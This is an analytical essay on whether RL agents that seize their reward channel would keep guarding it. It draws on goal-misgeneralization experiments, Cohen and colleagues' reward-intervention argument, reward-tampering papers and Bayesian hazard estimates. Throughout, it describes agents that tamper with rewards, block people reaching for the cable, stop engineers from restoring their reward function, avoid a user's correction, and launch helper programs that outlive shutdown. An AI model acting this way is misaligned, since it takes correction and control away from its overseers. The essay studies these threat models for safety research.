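An experiment with the video game CoinRun comes close to testing whether a critic's estimates change when the source of its reward is gone. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to run past obstacles to a coin that gave the only reward, worth 10. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

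The researchers also examined the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to value the place where the coin used to be, much like a critic that values the button even when its wire is cut.

When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor moved the agent on through the wall all 114 times it got there. So even if a critic rated threats correctly, this kind of agent might not respond to them.

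When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents were much better at going for the coin. In a maze game, however, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. There is no general figure for how many exceptions a learner needs.

One reason is that rare exceptions hardly affect the average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000, an agent that ignores it there loses at most 0.01% of the reward available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training with training that aims to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the expected shortfall from the best possible result, so a rare level can count as much as a common one. The paper proves that agents can learn the wrong goal when training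 approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, methods that look for high-regret levels were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, although they didn't always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret. Interruptions of the reward channel are also rare, so ordinary training would neglect them.

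### Familiar dangers in unfamiliar places

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested what agents avoid, whereas CoinRun tested what they seek. They trained deep Q-networks on five-by-five grids, each with one goal cell worth +1 and one lava cell worth −1. An episode ended at either cell or after 50 steps. The agents then faced grids they had never seen, without further learning. The researchers counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping on the lava as a catastrophe.

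The agents could play perfectly on their training grids and still walk into lava on new ones. Standard deep Q-networks did so even after training on 1,000 grids. The agents had met lava many times, and it looked the same and had the same effect on every grid, with only its position changing.

Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of nine networks, each trained separately from different starting weights. In one state they illustrate, an agent following a single network would have stepped into the lava, while the average of all nine favoured a safe move. The other was a classifier trained on every action the agent had taken, labelled by whether it led to catastrophe. During the test, the classifier blocked any action it rated too dangerous, and the agent moved on to its next choice. Both remedies reduced catastrophes significantly,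 even with few training grids. The classifier also seemed overcautious, since agents using it reached the goal less often than standard agents when there were more than 100 training grids.

An ensemble could help a seized agent in a similar way. Suppose nine critics predict 100 for blocking a hand. Eight also predict 100 for ignoring it, but the ninth, which happened to generalize from an old accident, predicts 60. The average prediction is therefore 100 for blocking and 95.6 for ignoring, so the agent blocks the hand. This works only if the other critics don't err in the opposite direction, and nothing in the agent's experience since the seizure would prevent such errors.

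The remedies did much less in a simplified CoinRun, where the agents had to jump over lava. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices didn't significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels. The researchers suspect that the reason was the delay between the fatal action and the catastrophe. On the grid, the fatal step leads straight into the lava, but in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, when it can no longer avoid it.

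After training on 10 levels, adding the disagreement between the five critics to their average prediction still gave better warning of a catastrophe one step ahead than the average alone. It helped less for catastrophes ten steps ahead, and less after training on more levels. A threat to a reward channel can be immediate, as when a hand has closed around the plug, or more distant, as when an engineer orders a replacement part. The first resembles the grid's lava, while the second is more like the start of a bad jump.

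### Newer tests, and what they needed

Later experiments have found similar gaps. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, each policy trained on one patient and then treated others whose bodies responded differently. With seven of the algorithms, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for the new patients. The eighth had kept its training patient in range only 37% of the time, so its result had little room to fall.

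Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that used a learned model to forecast each patient's glucose after the most likely actions, and discouraged actions forecast to take it out of range. Two of the algorithms gained about 14 points for patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, but two gained less than 1 for those without a pump. The shield's forecasts don't depend on the reward, so a similar shield could keep working after the reward channel was seized. But, like the fear model, it would protect the channel only if its designers had already marked a dead channel as dangerous.

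In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed what an action would cause without changing the action. For example, they asked a robot to clear a desk on which one object supported a heavier one, so that removing the lower object made the other fall. They tested five robot policies on 143 types of scene, each with a safe version and a trap. The policies succeeded in 80% to 96% of the safe scenes and triggered 79% to 93% of the traps, mostly by repeating the actions they used in the safe scenes. People shown a sample of the scenes recognized the hazards with high accuracy.

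Liu and colleagues also trained a separate vision-language model on scenes, proposed actions and their consequences. When the model checked each action beforehand, the rate of triggered traps fell by an average of 76 percentage points in simulation. It also worked on types of scene they had left out of its training. So knowledge of consequences can extend to new hazards, at least within one benchmark. But the model learned from thousands of recorded examples, including many accidents, while a seized agent's record since the seizure contains no accidents.

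Some agents adapt to new dangers from recent experience, without changing their weights. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such agents with obstacles near the centre of the map and tests them on other layouts. The agents have to learn where the obstacles are from the cost signals they receive when they hit one. If the cost signal comes through the same channel as the reward, the agent receives no cost signal to learn from after that channel is seized.

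### Earlier experience that would carry over

Interruptions during otherwise good work would be the most useful preparation. Suppose engineers unplugged the robot only after it had broken something. The critic would already have learned to predict 20 after a breakage, compared with 60 normally, so the hand on the cable would add no prediction error and the critic would not learn to associate it with a lower value. When a hand appears after the seizure and nothing is broken, this critic predicts the usual 100. If the engineers had sometimes unplugged the robot while it was working well, the hand would have been the only cue that predicted the fall from 60 to 20.

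The agent also needs to have had warning of the interruptions, and some of them should have been avoidable. The critic can learn from a sudden power cut that a dead channel is bad, but the agent gets no earlier sign to act on. A robot that was bolted to a bench learned that a hand on the cable leads to an outage whatever the robot does. Its critic predicts the loss but gives the same value, 20, to blocking the hand and ignoring it, so the robot has no reason to resist.

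The variety of past channel failures matters because a lesson about hands may not extend to a command sent over the network. If the agent has also experienced loose plugs, flat batteries and software faults, these may have only the channel's failure in common, and the critic is then more likely to value the channel itself. Lost games, collisions and low scores from a supervisor don't separate the channel from the task in this way, however many the agent has experienced. They would help only with a threat that happened to resemble them, such as an engineer who collides with objects while approaching.

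Standard training teaches an agent almost nothing about its reward channel failing. Kumar and colleagues point out that ordinary simulated environments assume the agent's actions can never corrupt its feedback. An agent trained only in such environments would know a great deal about failing at tasks, but it would never have seen its reward channel fail.

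## What a world model must contain before the danger counts

An agent that has never seen its reward channel fail can still predict the failure if it plans with a world model. A chess program rejects losing moves it has never played by working out what would follow from them, and an agent that has seized its reward channel could do the same when someone reaches for the cable. It will predict a loss only if it has a world model in which the channel is an object that can break, a reward predictor that outputs a low reward for the broken channel, and a planner that looks far enough ahead to reach the break.

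### One forecast, two values

In the cable example, reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.99. The planner imagines ignoring the hand, and the world model correctly forecasts that the cable comes out half the time. That forecast doesn't include any reward yet. The planner gets the reward by passing each imagined state to the reward predictor. If the predictor outputs 0 for every step after the cable comes out, ignoring the hand is worth 50.5, as before. If it outputs 1 for those steps, as it does for everything else, the value is

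1 + 0.99 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100) = 100

In the second case the agent accurately forecasts what the hand will do but has no reason to stop it. It also has no reason to stop the hand if its predictor outputs 0 for a loose cable but the hands in its world model never pull cables out, because no imagined sequence then reaches a loose cable.

The planner's horizon matters because most planners simulate only a limited number of steps, then use the critic's prediction for the state they have reached. If the critic has never trained on a dead channel, it may still predict 100 for a state where the channel is dead. The table shows the value of ignoring the hand for a planner that combines such a critic with a correct reward predictor.

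| Imagined steps with a dead channel before the critic takes over | Value of ignoring the hand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.5 |
| 15 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 80.4 |
| 200 | 57.1 |

One imagined step without reward is enough to make a strict maximizer block the threat, so even a short-sighted planner can respond to a hand already at the plug. Slower threats are harder to handle. If an engineer has ordered a tool that arrives in 30 steps and the planner imagines only 15, the imagined sequence ends with the channel intact and the critic adds its usual value of 100. Discounting also shrinks distant losses. A 50% chance of losing the whole channel 1,000 steps from now lowers the present value by only about 0.002, which noise in a neural network's predictions could easily hide.

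Imagined failures can also train the critic. DreamerV3, a world-model agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains its actor and critic mainly on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. If such an agent imagines a dead channel with a predicted reward of 0, its critic gets the same error of −1 as it would from a real outage, but the agent loses no real reward. The earlier argument that a critic can't learn to value a threat after the seizure doesn't apply here, because it assumed a critic that trains only on the rewards the agent receives. However, the imagined sequences usually follow the agent's own policy. If the actor blocks every real hand, it also blocks the imagined ones, and the critic still has no examples of ignoring them.

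### A reward predictor trained on perfect reward

For a board game, programmers can write the reward predictor themselves, since they know what counts as a win. Agents that learn their world model usually learn the reward predictor too. DreamerV3, for example, trains one part of its network to predict the agent's observations and another to predict the reward, both from stored experience.

After the seizure, every new training example has a reward of 1. The reward predictor is now in the critic's earlier position, because its new data are equally consistent with a loose cable bringing a reward of 0 or 1. We can use the small critic with a shared bias as the reward predictor. With its parameters starting at zero, and after training on 99 states that each brought a reward of 1, it outputs 0.99 for a state that was not in its training data. The planner then values a dead channel at 99 instead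 of 0, and values ignoring the hand at 99.5.

Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs drift towards the average label on unfamiliar inputs. This finding applies more directly to a reward predictor than to a critic, because a reward predictor, like those networks, learns from fixed labels. After the seizure the average label is 1, so a predictor that drifted all the way to the average would output 1 for a loose cable.

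Old experience should last longer in a reward predictor than in a critic. For the agent that had seen its cable unplugged before the seizure, each blocked hand contradicted what the critic had learned, but not what a reward predictor would have learned, because it showed only that the reward is 1 when the cable stays in. The predictor's output for a loose cable can therefore stay at 0 unless other training overwrites it, and the planner can use that 0 to recalculate the loss every time a hand appears.

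An agent without such memories might still predict that the reward channel can fail if it treats reward as one more sensor reading. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* describes an advanced agent that models how its rewards arise just as it models its other observations. If it has seen a camera's picture disappear when the camera was unplugged, it could expect the reward signal to disappear in the same way. It would also have to know what the learner records when no signal arrives. The software might record a 0, skip the step or repeat the last value it received. If it repeats the last value, pulling out the cable after a reward of 1 leaves the recorded reward at 1.

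### Rats that sought out a taste they had hated

In one experiment, an outcome gained value before the rats had ever experienced it as good. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever appeared with a particular sound, a solution as salty as the Dead Sea would be squirted into their mouths. The rats learned to turn away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar, and a third signalled nothing.

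After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever again, without any salt. The rats went to it on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

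A temporal-difference critic couldn't produce this result, because its value for the salt lever would have stayed negative until the rat tasted salt in its new state and liked it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats used a form of world model, in that they had learned that the lever meant salt and worked out its value from their current state. But they also point out that a search through remembered outcomes would have found only nasty salty tastes. The new value therefore had to come from something else.

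The value the rats placed on salt was probably inborn. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) describes salt appetite as an innate instinct. Hormones signal that the body is short of sodium, and the brain then treats the taste of salt differently. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this by giving a reinforcement learner a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its balanced state. The rats had to learn what the lever predicted, but not that salt is good for a body that lacks it.

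For a seized agent, the equivalent would be a reward predictor with a built-in rule that a dead channel gives zero reward. A designer could write such a rule, but an agent couldn't learn it from pinned reward. The rule would also have to persist through later training. Greenwood and colleagues found that one day of drinking strongly salted water changed rats' appetite for salt, so experience can alter even an inborn value.

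The comparison is also weaker for an agent that deliberately plans its actions. Pressing the lever had never brought the rats any salt, so they were reacting to a cue and not carrying out a plan. Dayan and Berridge suggest that deliberate choices may depend on memories of how an outcome felt. If so, an animal may have to taste the outcome again in its new state before its choices change. A planner with a learned reward predictor is more like that animal. Salt may be a special case even for deliberate choices, because in older experiments that Dayan and Berridge cite, salt-deprived rats worked for cues they had learned to associate with salt.

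### World models that leave out the cable

A good reward predictor doesn't help if the world model omits the cable, and some training methods don't require the model to include it. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without knowing their rules, plans with a model whose internal state only has to support predictions of the reward, the value and the program's own choice of action. The model doesn't have to predict what the program will observe, so it can leave out any detail that doesn't affect those three predictions. This is useful in video games with a lot of irrelevant scenery.

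Grimm and colleagues gave a precise version of this idea in 2020, under the name value equivalence. Take a policy and a value function v, and calculate

expected reward + γ × expected v(next state)

for each state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same results as the environment for every policy and value function in a chosen set. The smaller the set, the more models qualify.

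Pinned reward makes this test almost meaningless. Once the critic predicts 100 everywhere, the result for every step in the agent's record is

1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

whatever the next state is. A model would pass if it forecast that every hand withdraws by itself, or if it contained only a single state and no cable at all. A planner that used such a model would get the right value for everything the agent had done since the seizure, and it would also get 100 for ignoring the hand.

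Because MuZero predicts its own actions, its model would retain some information about the threat. If the agent blocks every hand, the model has to represent hands to predict when the agent will block, but it doesn't have to represent what an unblocked hand would do.

A model that predicts observations, like DreamerV3's, has more need to represent the reward cable, as long as a camera can see it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that such a model needs to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal it. The same applies to a cable behind a wall, because while the cable works, the agent's observations are the same as if it weren't there.

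Designers could also supply the knowledge in advance. Cohen writes in his essay that he expects many advanced agents to use world models trained beforehand, much as developers now build on pretrained networks. Such a model might already cover plugs, power cuts and engineers when the agent receives its first reward. The agent would still have to find out which cable carries its own reward.

### From a magic box to a guarded camera

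*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, the 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues, describes how an agent might learn what its reward depends on. Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent's past rewards always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's picture, so reward could depend on either.

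Cohen's essay lists the paper's six assumptions, which in plainer words are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it takes the benefits of learning more into account.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
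5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to an experiment in which the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and receives the number on the paper as its reward. This refutes the hypothesis that reward depends on the box. From then on, the agent's best plan is to make sure the camera always records a 1. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter say that asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could damage the camera. Cohen says on Hear This Idea that the agent would even act to cut its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million.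 Assumptions 5 and 6 imply that people probably couldn't stop the agent.

The agent's knowledge that the camera can fail comes from assumption 1. The agent learns from the experiment that reward depends on what the camera records, which improves its reward predictor. When it imagines the camera recording a 0, it now predicts a reward of 0. But the agent only held up a piece of paper, so it didn't learn from the experiment that cameras break or that people might take the paper away. A human in its position would think of both, and under assumption 1 the agent is at least as good at thinking of such possibilities. The argument therefore depends on assuming that the agent has general knowledge that a learner with pinned reward might lack.

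Cohen defends assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each for 50 rounds. To do well, it has to spend the early rounds testing hypotheses about what earns points. This is a good reason to expect hypothesis testing in an agent that learns new tasks quickly, but a weaker reason to expect it to last after the seizure, when the agent no longer has new tasks to learn. Hypothesis testing would remain if the programmers built it into the agent's planner, but it might fade like other learned skills if the agent acquired it through training.

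Assumption 3 can fail too, as Cohen acknowledges. For an agent that has only ever played chess, a world consisting of a chessboard is a much simpler hypothesis than a world with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that holds the reward. The agent would probably never consider the second hypothesis, so its plans would not account for a reward channel or for anyone who might interfere with it.

On Hear This Idea, Cohen also discusses an agent that only sets the memory cell holding its reward to the maximum, without keeping people away from the computer. He says that no world model would predict close to the maximum reward for this plan, because people might intervene. That is too strong, because a model in which nobody ever intervenes does predict it, and after a long period without interventions that model fits everything the agent has seen. How much weight the agent gives this model depends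 on its beliefs about the hazard, the chance per step that the channel fails.

The argument also needs an agent that plans for the long term. Cohen says that an agent interested only in its next five rewards, for example, shouldn't behave this way, because an experiment would take up too much of the time it cares about. Such an agent could still guard its cable when a hand appears. If it adds up its next five rewards without discounting, blocking the hand earns 5 rewards and ignoring it earns 3 on average. An agent that counts only the next reward would be indifferent, because that reward arrives either way.

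Cohen's essay includes another case in which an agent plans for reward without experiencing it. The agent stops seeing its rewards, knows this, and goes on maximizing the reward it would have received. It can no longer test whether reward depends on the box or the camera, so it plans for both. It puts a 1 in front of the camera and uses vast resources to protect it, and it also tries to improve the world so that the number on the box goes up. This is only a thought experiment, but it seems right that a planning agent could guard a camera that had never given it a tampered reward.

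### A taped button and a rewritten function

This reasoning requires a reward predictor that still gives different outputs for different futures. In an online forum, one participant argued that an agent that taped down its reward button would stop anyone from removing the tape rather than sink into bliss. Another agreed about the tape, but argued that a more thorough hack would destroy the agent's ability to plan. If the reward function returns the maximum for every input, the agent has no way to compare actions.

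Both can be right, because they describe different changes. Tape changes the reward the agent receives. The reward predictor can still output 0 for an imagined future in which someone has removed the tape, so the agent has a reason to guard the tape. Rewriting the reward function has the same effect as tape if the planner has its own learned reward predictor, at least until that predictor has trained on enough perfect reward to output 1 for everything. But some planners run the reward function itself on imagined states. After the rewrite, such a planner would score a dead channel at 1 per step and value blocking the hand and ignoring it equally, at 100.

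However, the agent decides on the rewrite while it can still plan. If it foresees that it will end up idle and defenceless, it has a reason to arrange protection first. Cohen's essay describes how the agent could do this by launching a helper program that keeps securing the reward even if someone switches the original agent off. The reward channel might then be well guarded even if the agent could no longer recognise threats, because the agent would have arranged the protection before the seizure, when it could still predict a loss.

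Even when the reward functions differ, the agent's incentive depends on which of them scores the plan. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares a standard agent, which scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force at that time, with an agent that scores the whole future with its current function. Suppose that the function now returns 1 for everything, and an engineer is about to restore the original, under which the agent would earn an average of 0.6 per step:

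| Function that scores the plan | Value of stopping the engineer | Value of letting the engineer proceed |
|---|---|---|
| The one in force at each future step | 100 | 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4 |
| The current one | 100 | 100 |

The standard agent has a reason to stop the engineer, and the other agent doesn't. But the design that makes the second agent indifferent to the engineer would also have given it little reason to rewrite its function in the first place. Before the rewrite, its current function was the original one, so getting a perfect score from a different function later would have counted for nothing.

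A small grid world in the paper shows that an agent may guard its reward function even when it isn't seeking a higher reward. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. The best policy for a standard agent is to change the function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. An agent that scores plans with its current function, and takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A similar agent that ignores this effect doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. The rock collector protects its function because the function favours futures in which the agent keeps collecting rocks, and it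 would have no reason to do so if the function valued all futures equally.

The paper notes in a footnote that an agent has no incentive to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. This is true of changes the agent might make to increase its reward, but it doesn't seem to hold if someone else can change the function back. By the paper's definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Keeping the engineer out meets both conditions for the standard agent in the table.

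Cohen objects in an essay that an agent which knows its reward function doesn't need to model it, and that an agent with no model of how its actions could change the function won't try to change it. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't defend the function either. If the agent saw an engineer replace the reward program, its planner would not predict any loss of reward.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) runs simplified versions of AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent explores a maze in search of a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a self-modification tile, which makes everything the agent perceives maximally rewarding. The agent plans six steps ahead. It explores normally until the self-modification tile comes within that range, then heads straight for it. Afterwards it stops doing anything useful, because every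 action brings the same maximal reward.

A good planner should behave this way if nothing can undo the modification, and Aslanides describes nothing that could. The demonstration therefore confirms that perfect reward can leave a planner without a preference, but it doesn't test whether the agent would guard its reward from someone who could take it away. The agent planned only six steps ahead, so it could plan for such a person only if the loss was at most six steps away.

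## How surviving changes an agent's estimate of the danger

Suppose a planning agent's model includes the possibility that its reward channel will fail and then bring no reward. To decide how much protection is worth, the agent also needs to estimate how likely failure is. A long run without failures should lower that estimate, so the agent might gradually lose its reason to guard the channel.

### A hazard that shrinks with every safe step

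A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible hazard (failure probability per step). After each step, it multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed outcome under that hazard, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A safe step has a probability of 0.5 if the hazard is 0.5, and 0.99 if the hazard is 0.01, so every safe step shifts belief towards lower hazards.

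If the prior is uniform, with every hazard from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average hazard after n safe steps is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) recounts how Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He believed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since creation, so he put the probability that it wouldn't rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

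A hazard lowers the value of the channel in the same way as heavier discounting, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain. Each future reward counts only if the channel lasts long enough to deliver it. With a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a hazard of h, the value is

1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − h))

Perfect protection would bring this back to 100, so protection is worth the difference:

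| Safe steps (n) | Estimated hazard | Value of the unprotected channel | Value of perfect protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 98.0 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| 998 | 0.001 | 91.0 | 9.0 |
| 9,998 | 0.0001 | 99.0 | 1.0 |

For any n, the last column equals 9,900 / (n + 101), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. A strict maximizer that can protect its channel without giving up any reward will therefore always do so, but the reward it will give up for protection shrinks with each safe step. After 9,998 safe steps, perfect protection is worth about one step's reward. Cohen's agent, which acts to cut its risk from one in a million to one in ten million, would gain about 0.009 of a step's reward if those are risks per step.

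The table is an approximation because it treats the average hazard as if it were the known hazard. After 98 safe steps, a known hazard of 0.01 would give the channel a 37% chance of lasting another 100 steps. Under the agent's actual beliefs the chance is 50%, because the hazard may well be much lower than 0.01. If the agent works out the value for each possible hazard and then averages, protection is worth about 40 instead of 49.75 after 98 safe steps, and 8.4 instead of 9.0 after 998.

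How fast the estimated hazard falls depends on the prior. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes a continuous-time model in which the expected hazard after surviving for time t is α / (β + t), where α and β describe the prior. With α = 100 and β = 10,000, the agent starts with an expected hazard of 0.01, which halves after 10,000 safe steps. Protection is still worth about 33 at that point.

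Other priors make the agent's estimate of the hazard fall faster. Suppose the agent assigns probability one half to the channel never failing and spreads the other half uniformly over the possible hazards. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* derives an estimated hazard of 1/(n + 2)² for this prior. After 98 safe steps, the agent is 99% sure that the channel can't fail, and protection is worth only about 0.4.

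### Death as missing probability

An agent that is still running when its reward cable comes out can observe that its reward has stopped. But if an engineer switches off the whole computer, the agent observes nothing more. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out how an ideal agent would reason about such an ending. They mainly study AIXI, the theoretical agent that Aslanides simplified for a web browser. AIXI assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, favoring simpler ones, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

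Normally, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to 1. Under some of AIXI's hypotheses they add up to less, because these hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, and no general method can exclude them. Suppose one hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.5 to seeing an intact cable after the agent ignores a hand, and 0 to every other observation. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.5 as the probability of death, meaning that the agent observes nothing more and takes no more actions.

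They prove that the agent values this kind of death the same as a permanent state with a reward of 0. A return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the probability of receiving it, so missing probability adds nothing to the sum. In the example, ignoring the hand is therefore worth 50.5, the same as when the cable came out half the time and reward stayed at 0.

The agent therefore doesn't need an explicit idea of death to avoid it. It also doesn't need a reward predictor that outputs 0 for a dead channel, because death leaves no later state for the predictor to score. But if a loose cable disconnects the reward channel while the agent's camera still works, the agent expects more observations, and a predictor trained only on perfect reward may give each of them a 1.

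### Why survivors come to believe they are safe

Martin and colleagues compare a risky world with a safe counterpart, in which the probabilities of the next observation are scaled up to add to 1. Suppose the risky world has a hazard of 0.01 per step and the agent initially considers the two worlds equally likely. The probability of surviving a step is 0.99 in the risky world and 1 in the safe one, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky world relative to the safe one by 0.99. After 459 steps, the agent considers the risky world about a hundredth as likely as the safe one.

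They prove that this ratio never rises, and that it falls whenever the agent survives a step that could have killed it. Only the agent's death could favour the risky world, and the agent can't learn from that, so each danger it survives makes it more confident that it was safe.

A further theorem, which covers all of AIXI's hypotheses together, shows that AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero over time on the path it actually takes, whatever the true probability. To prove this, Martin and colleagues add up, over all time, the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe counterpart. The expected total can't exceed a fixed limit, which depends on how complex the safe counterpart is, so the differences must shrink towards zero.

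The theorem describes agents that survive, and there may be few of them. With a constant hazard of 0.01 per step, an agent has about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 steps, and the probability that it lasts forever is zero.

### The agent that never jumps

The agent's estimate of the danger goes to zero only for the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other is a jump that certainly kills it. AIXI never jumps, so it learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Its observations would be the same whether jumping were fatal or harmless, so its relative belief in those two possibilities doesn't change.

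A hand on the cable can have either effect on the agent's beliefs, depending on what the agent does about it. Give the agent a uniform prior over the probability that an ignored hand pulls out the cable:

| Experience with hands | Estimated risk of ignoring the next one | Value of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50.5 |
| Blocked a million | 1/2 | 50.5 |
| Ignored 5, all harmless | 1/7 | 85.9 |
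| Ignored 98, all harmless | 1/100 | 99.0 |

An agent that blocks every hand learns nothing about what hands would do, so its prior stays the same, as in the earlier two-world argument. Here the prior includes a substantial risk, so the agent keeps its full motive to block. An agent that ignores hands and survives gradually loses that motive. The agent with the least evidence about hands therefore has the strongest reason to block them. Similarly, people who could press a button to prevent a shock kept expecting a shock if they didn't press it.

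The result in the table depends on the agent keeping a separate hazard estimate for ignored hands. If it uses a single estimate for all steps, it counts steps with no hand and steps where it blocked a hand as safe steps, so its estimate falls even if it blocks every hand. A hazard that is the same whatever the agent does also gives it no reason to block anything. The prior therefore has to include the possibility that the danger depends on the agent's actions.

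### Does survival mislead?

An agent that survives a failure can correct an estimate that has fallen too low. For example, the agent that had seen 98 safe steps was 99% sure its channel could never fail, and it estimated the hazard at 1 in 10,000. If the cable then comes out and someone plugs it back in, the agent now knows that the channel can fail, and its estimated hazard rises to about 2%, roughly 200 times higher.

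If a failure ends all observation, the agent never gets this correction. Every record it can examine is free of such failures, however dangerous the world is. This observation selection effect arises only for failures that end observation, because an agent that keeps observing after a failure can record it.

Philosophers disagree about whether this effect makes survivors overconfident. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would leave no observers. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* similarly argues that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years doesn't show that such events are rare, because no observer could have found that their own species had died out.

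Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is ordinary evidence of low risk. He imagines a Martian, safe from anything that happens on Earth, who studies Earth's history and finds no fatal eruptions. The Martian could have found one, so no selection effect applies, and the Martian should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history has essentially the same evidence, so both should reach the same estimate.

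The opposing argument relies partly on a calculation that Thomas accepts. Suppose that each generation faces a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that life survives only one eruption in ten. Survivors would typically find eruptions in 1 generation out of 11, though the true rate is 5.5 times higher. But life in such a world has only a 55% chance of surviving each generation, so a long history is strong evidence against living in one. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reasonable estimate of the true rate.

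The same reasoning works for seized agents. Imagine 1,000 agents in worlds with a hazard of 0.01 and 1,000 in safe worlds. After 459 steps, about 10 of the first group are left and all of the second. Each survivor is about 99% sure that it is in a safe world, and about 99% of the survivors are. Thomas is right that they haven't made a mistake in reasoning. The 10 agents in dangerous worlds are still wrong, and none of them will get evidence of it in time to protect itself. (The calculation also assumes that the agents' prior matches the actual mix of worlds.)

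### When the end of reward is no loss

Death has been the worst outcome so far because rewards ranged from 0 to 1. Missing probability adds 0 to the return on any scale, so the designers' choice of scale determines whether death is good or bad. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids actions that lead to certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks them out if all rewards are negative.

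For an agent whose reward is pinned at the maximum, there are three cases:

| Range of rewards | Pinned reward | Return if the agent continues | Return if it ends after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 to −1 | −1 | −100 | −1 |

If the maximum reward is 0, an agent that has seized its reward channel is indifferent between continuing and being switched off. Martin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that at least one action always has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make. Before seizing the channel, however, the agent did have a decision to make. If it earned −0.4 per step on average, its return was −40, and it could have raised this to 0 by either seizing the channel or destroying itself.

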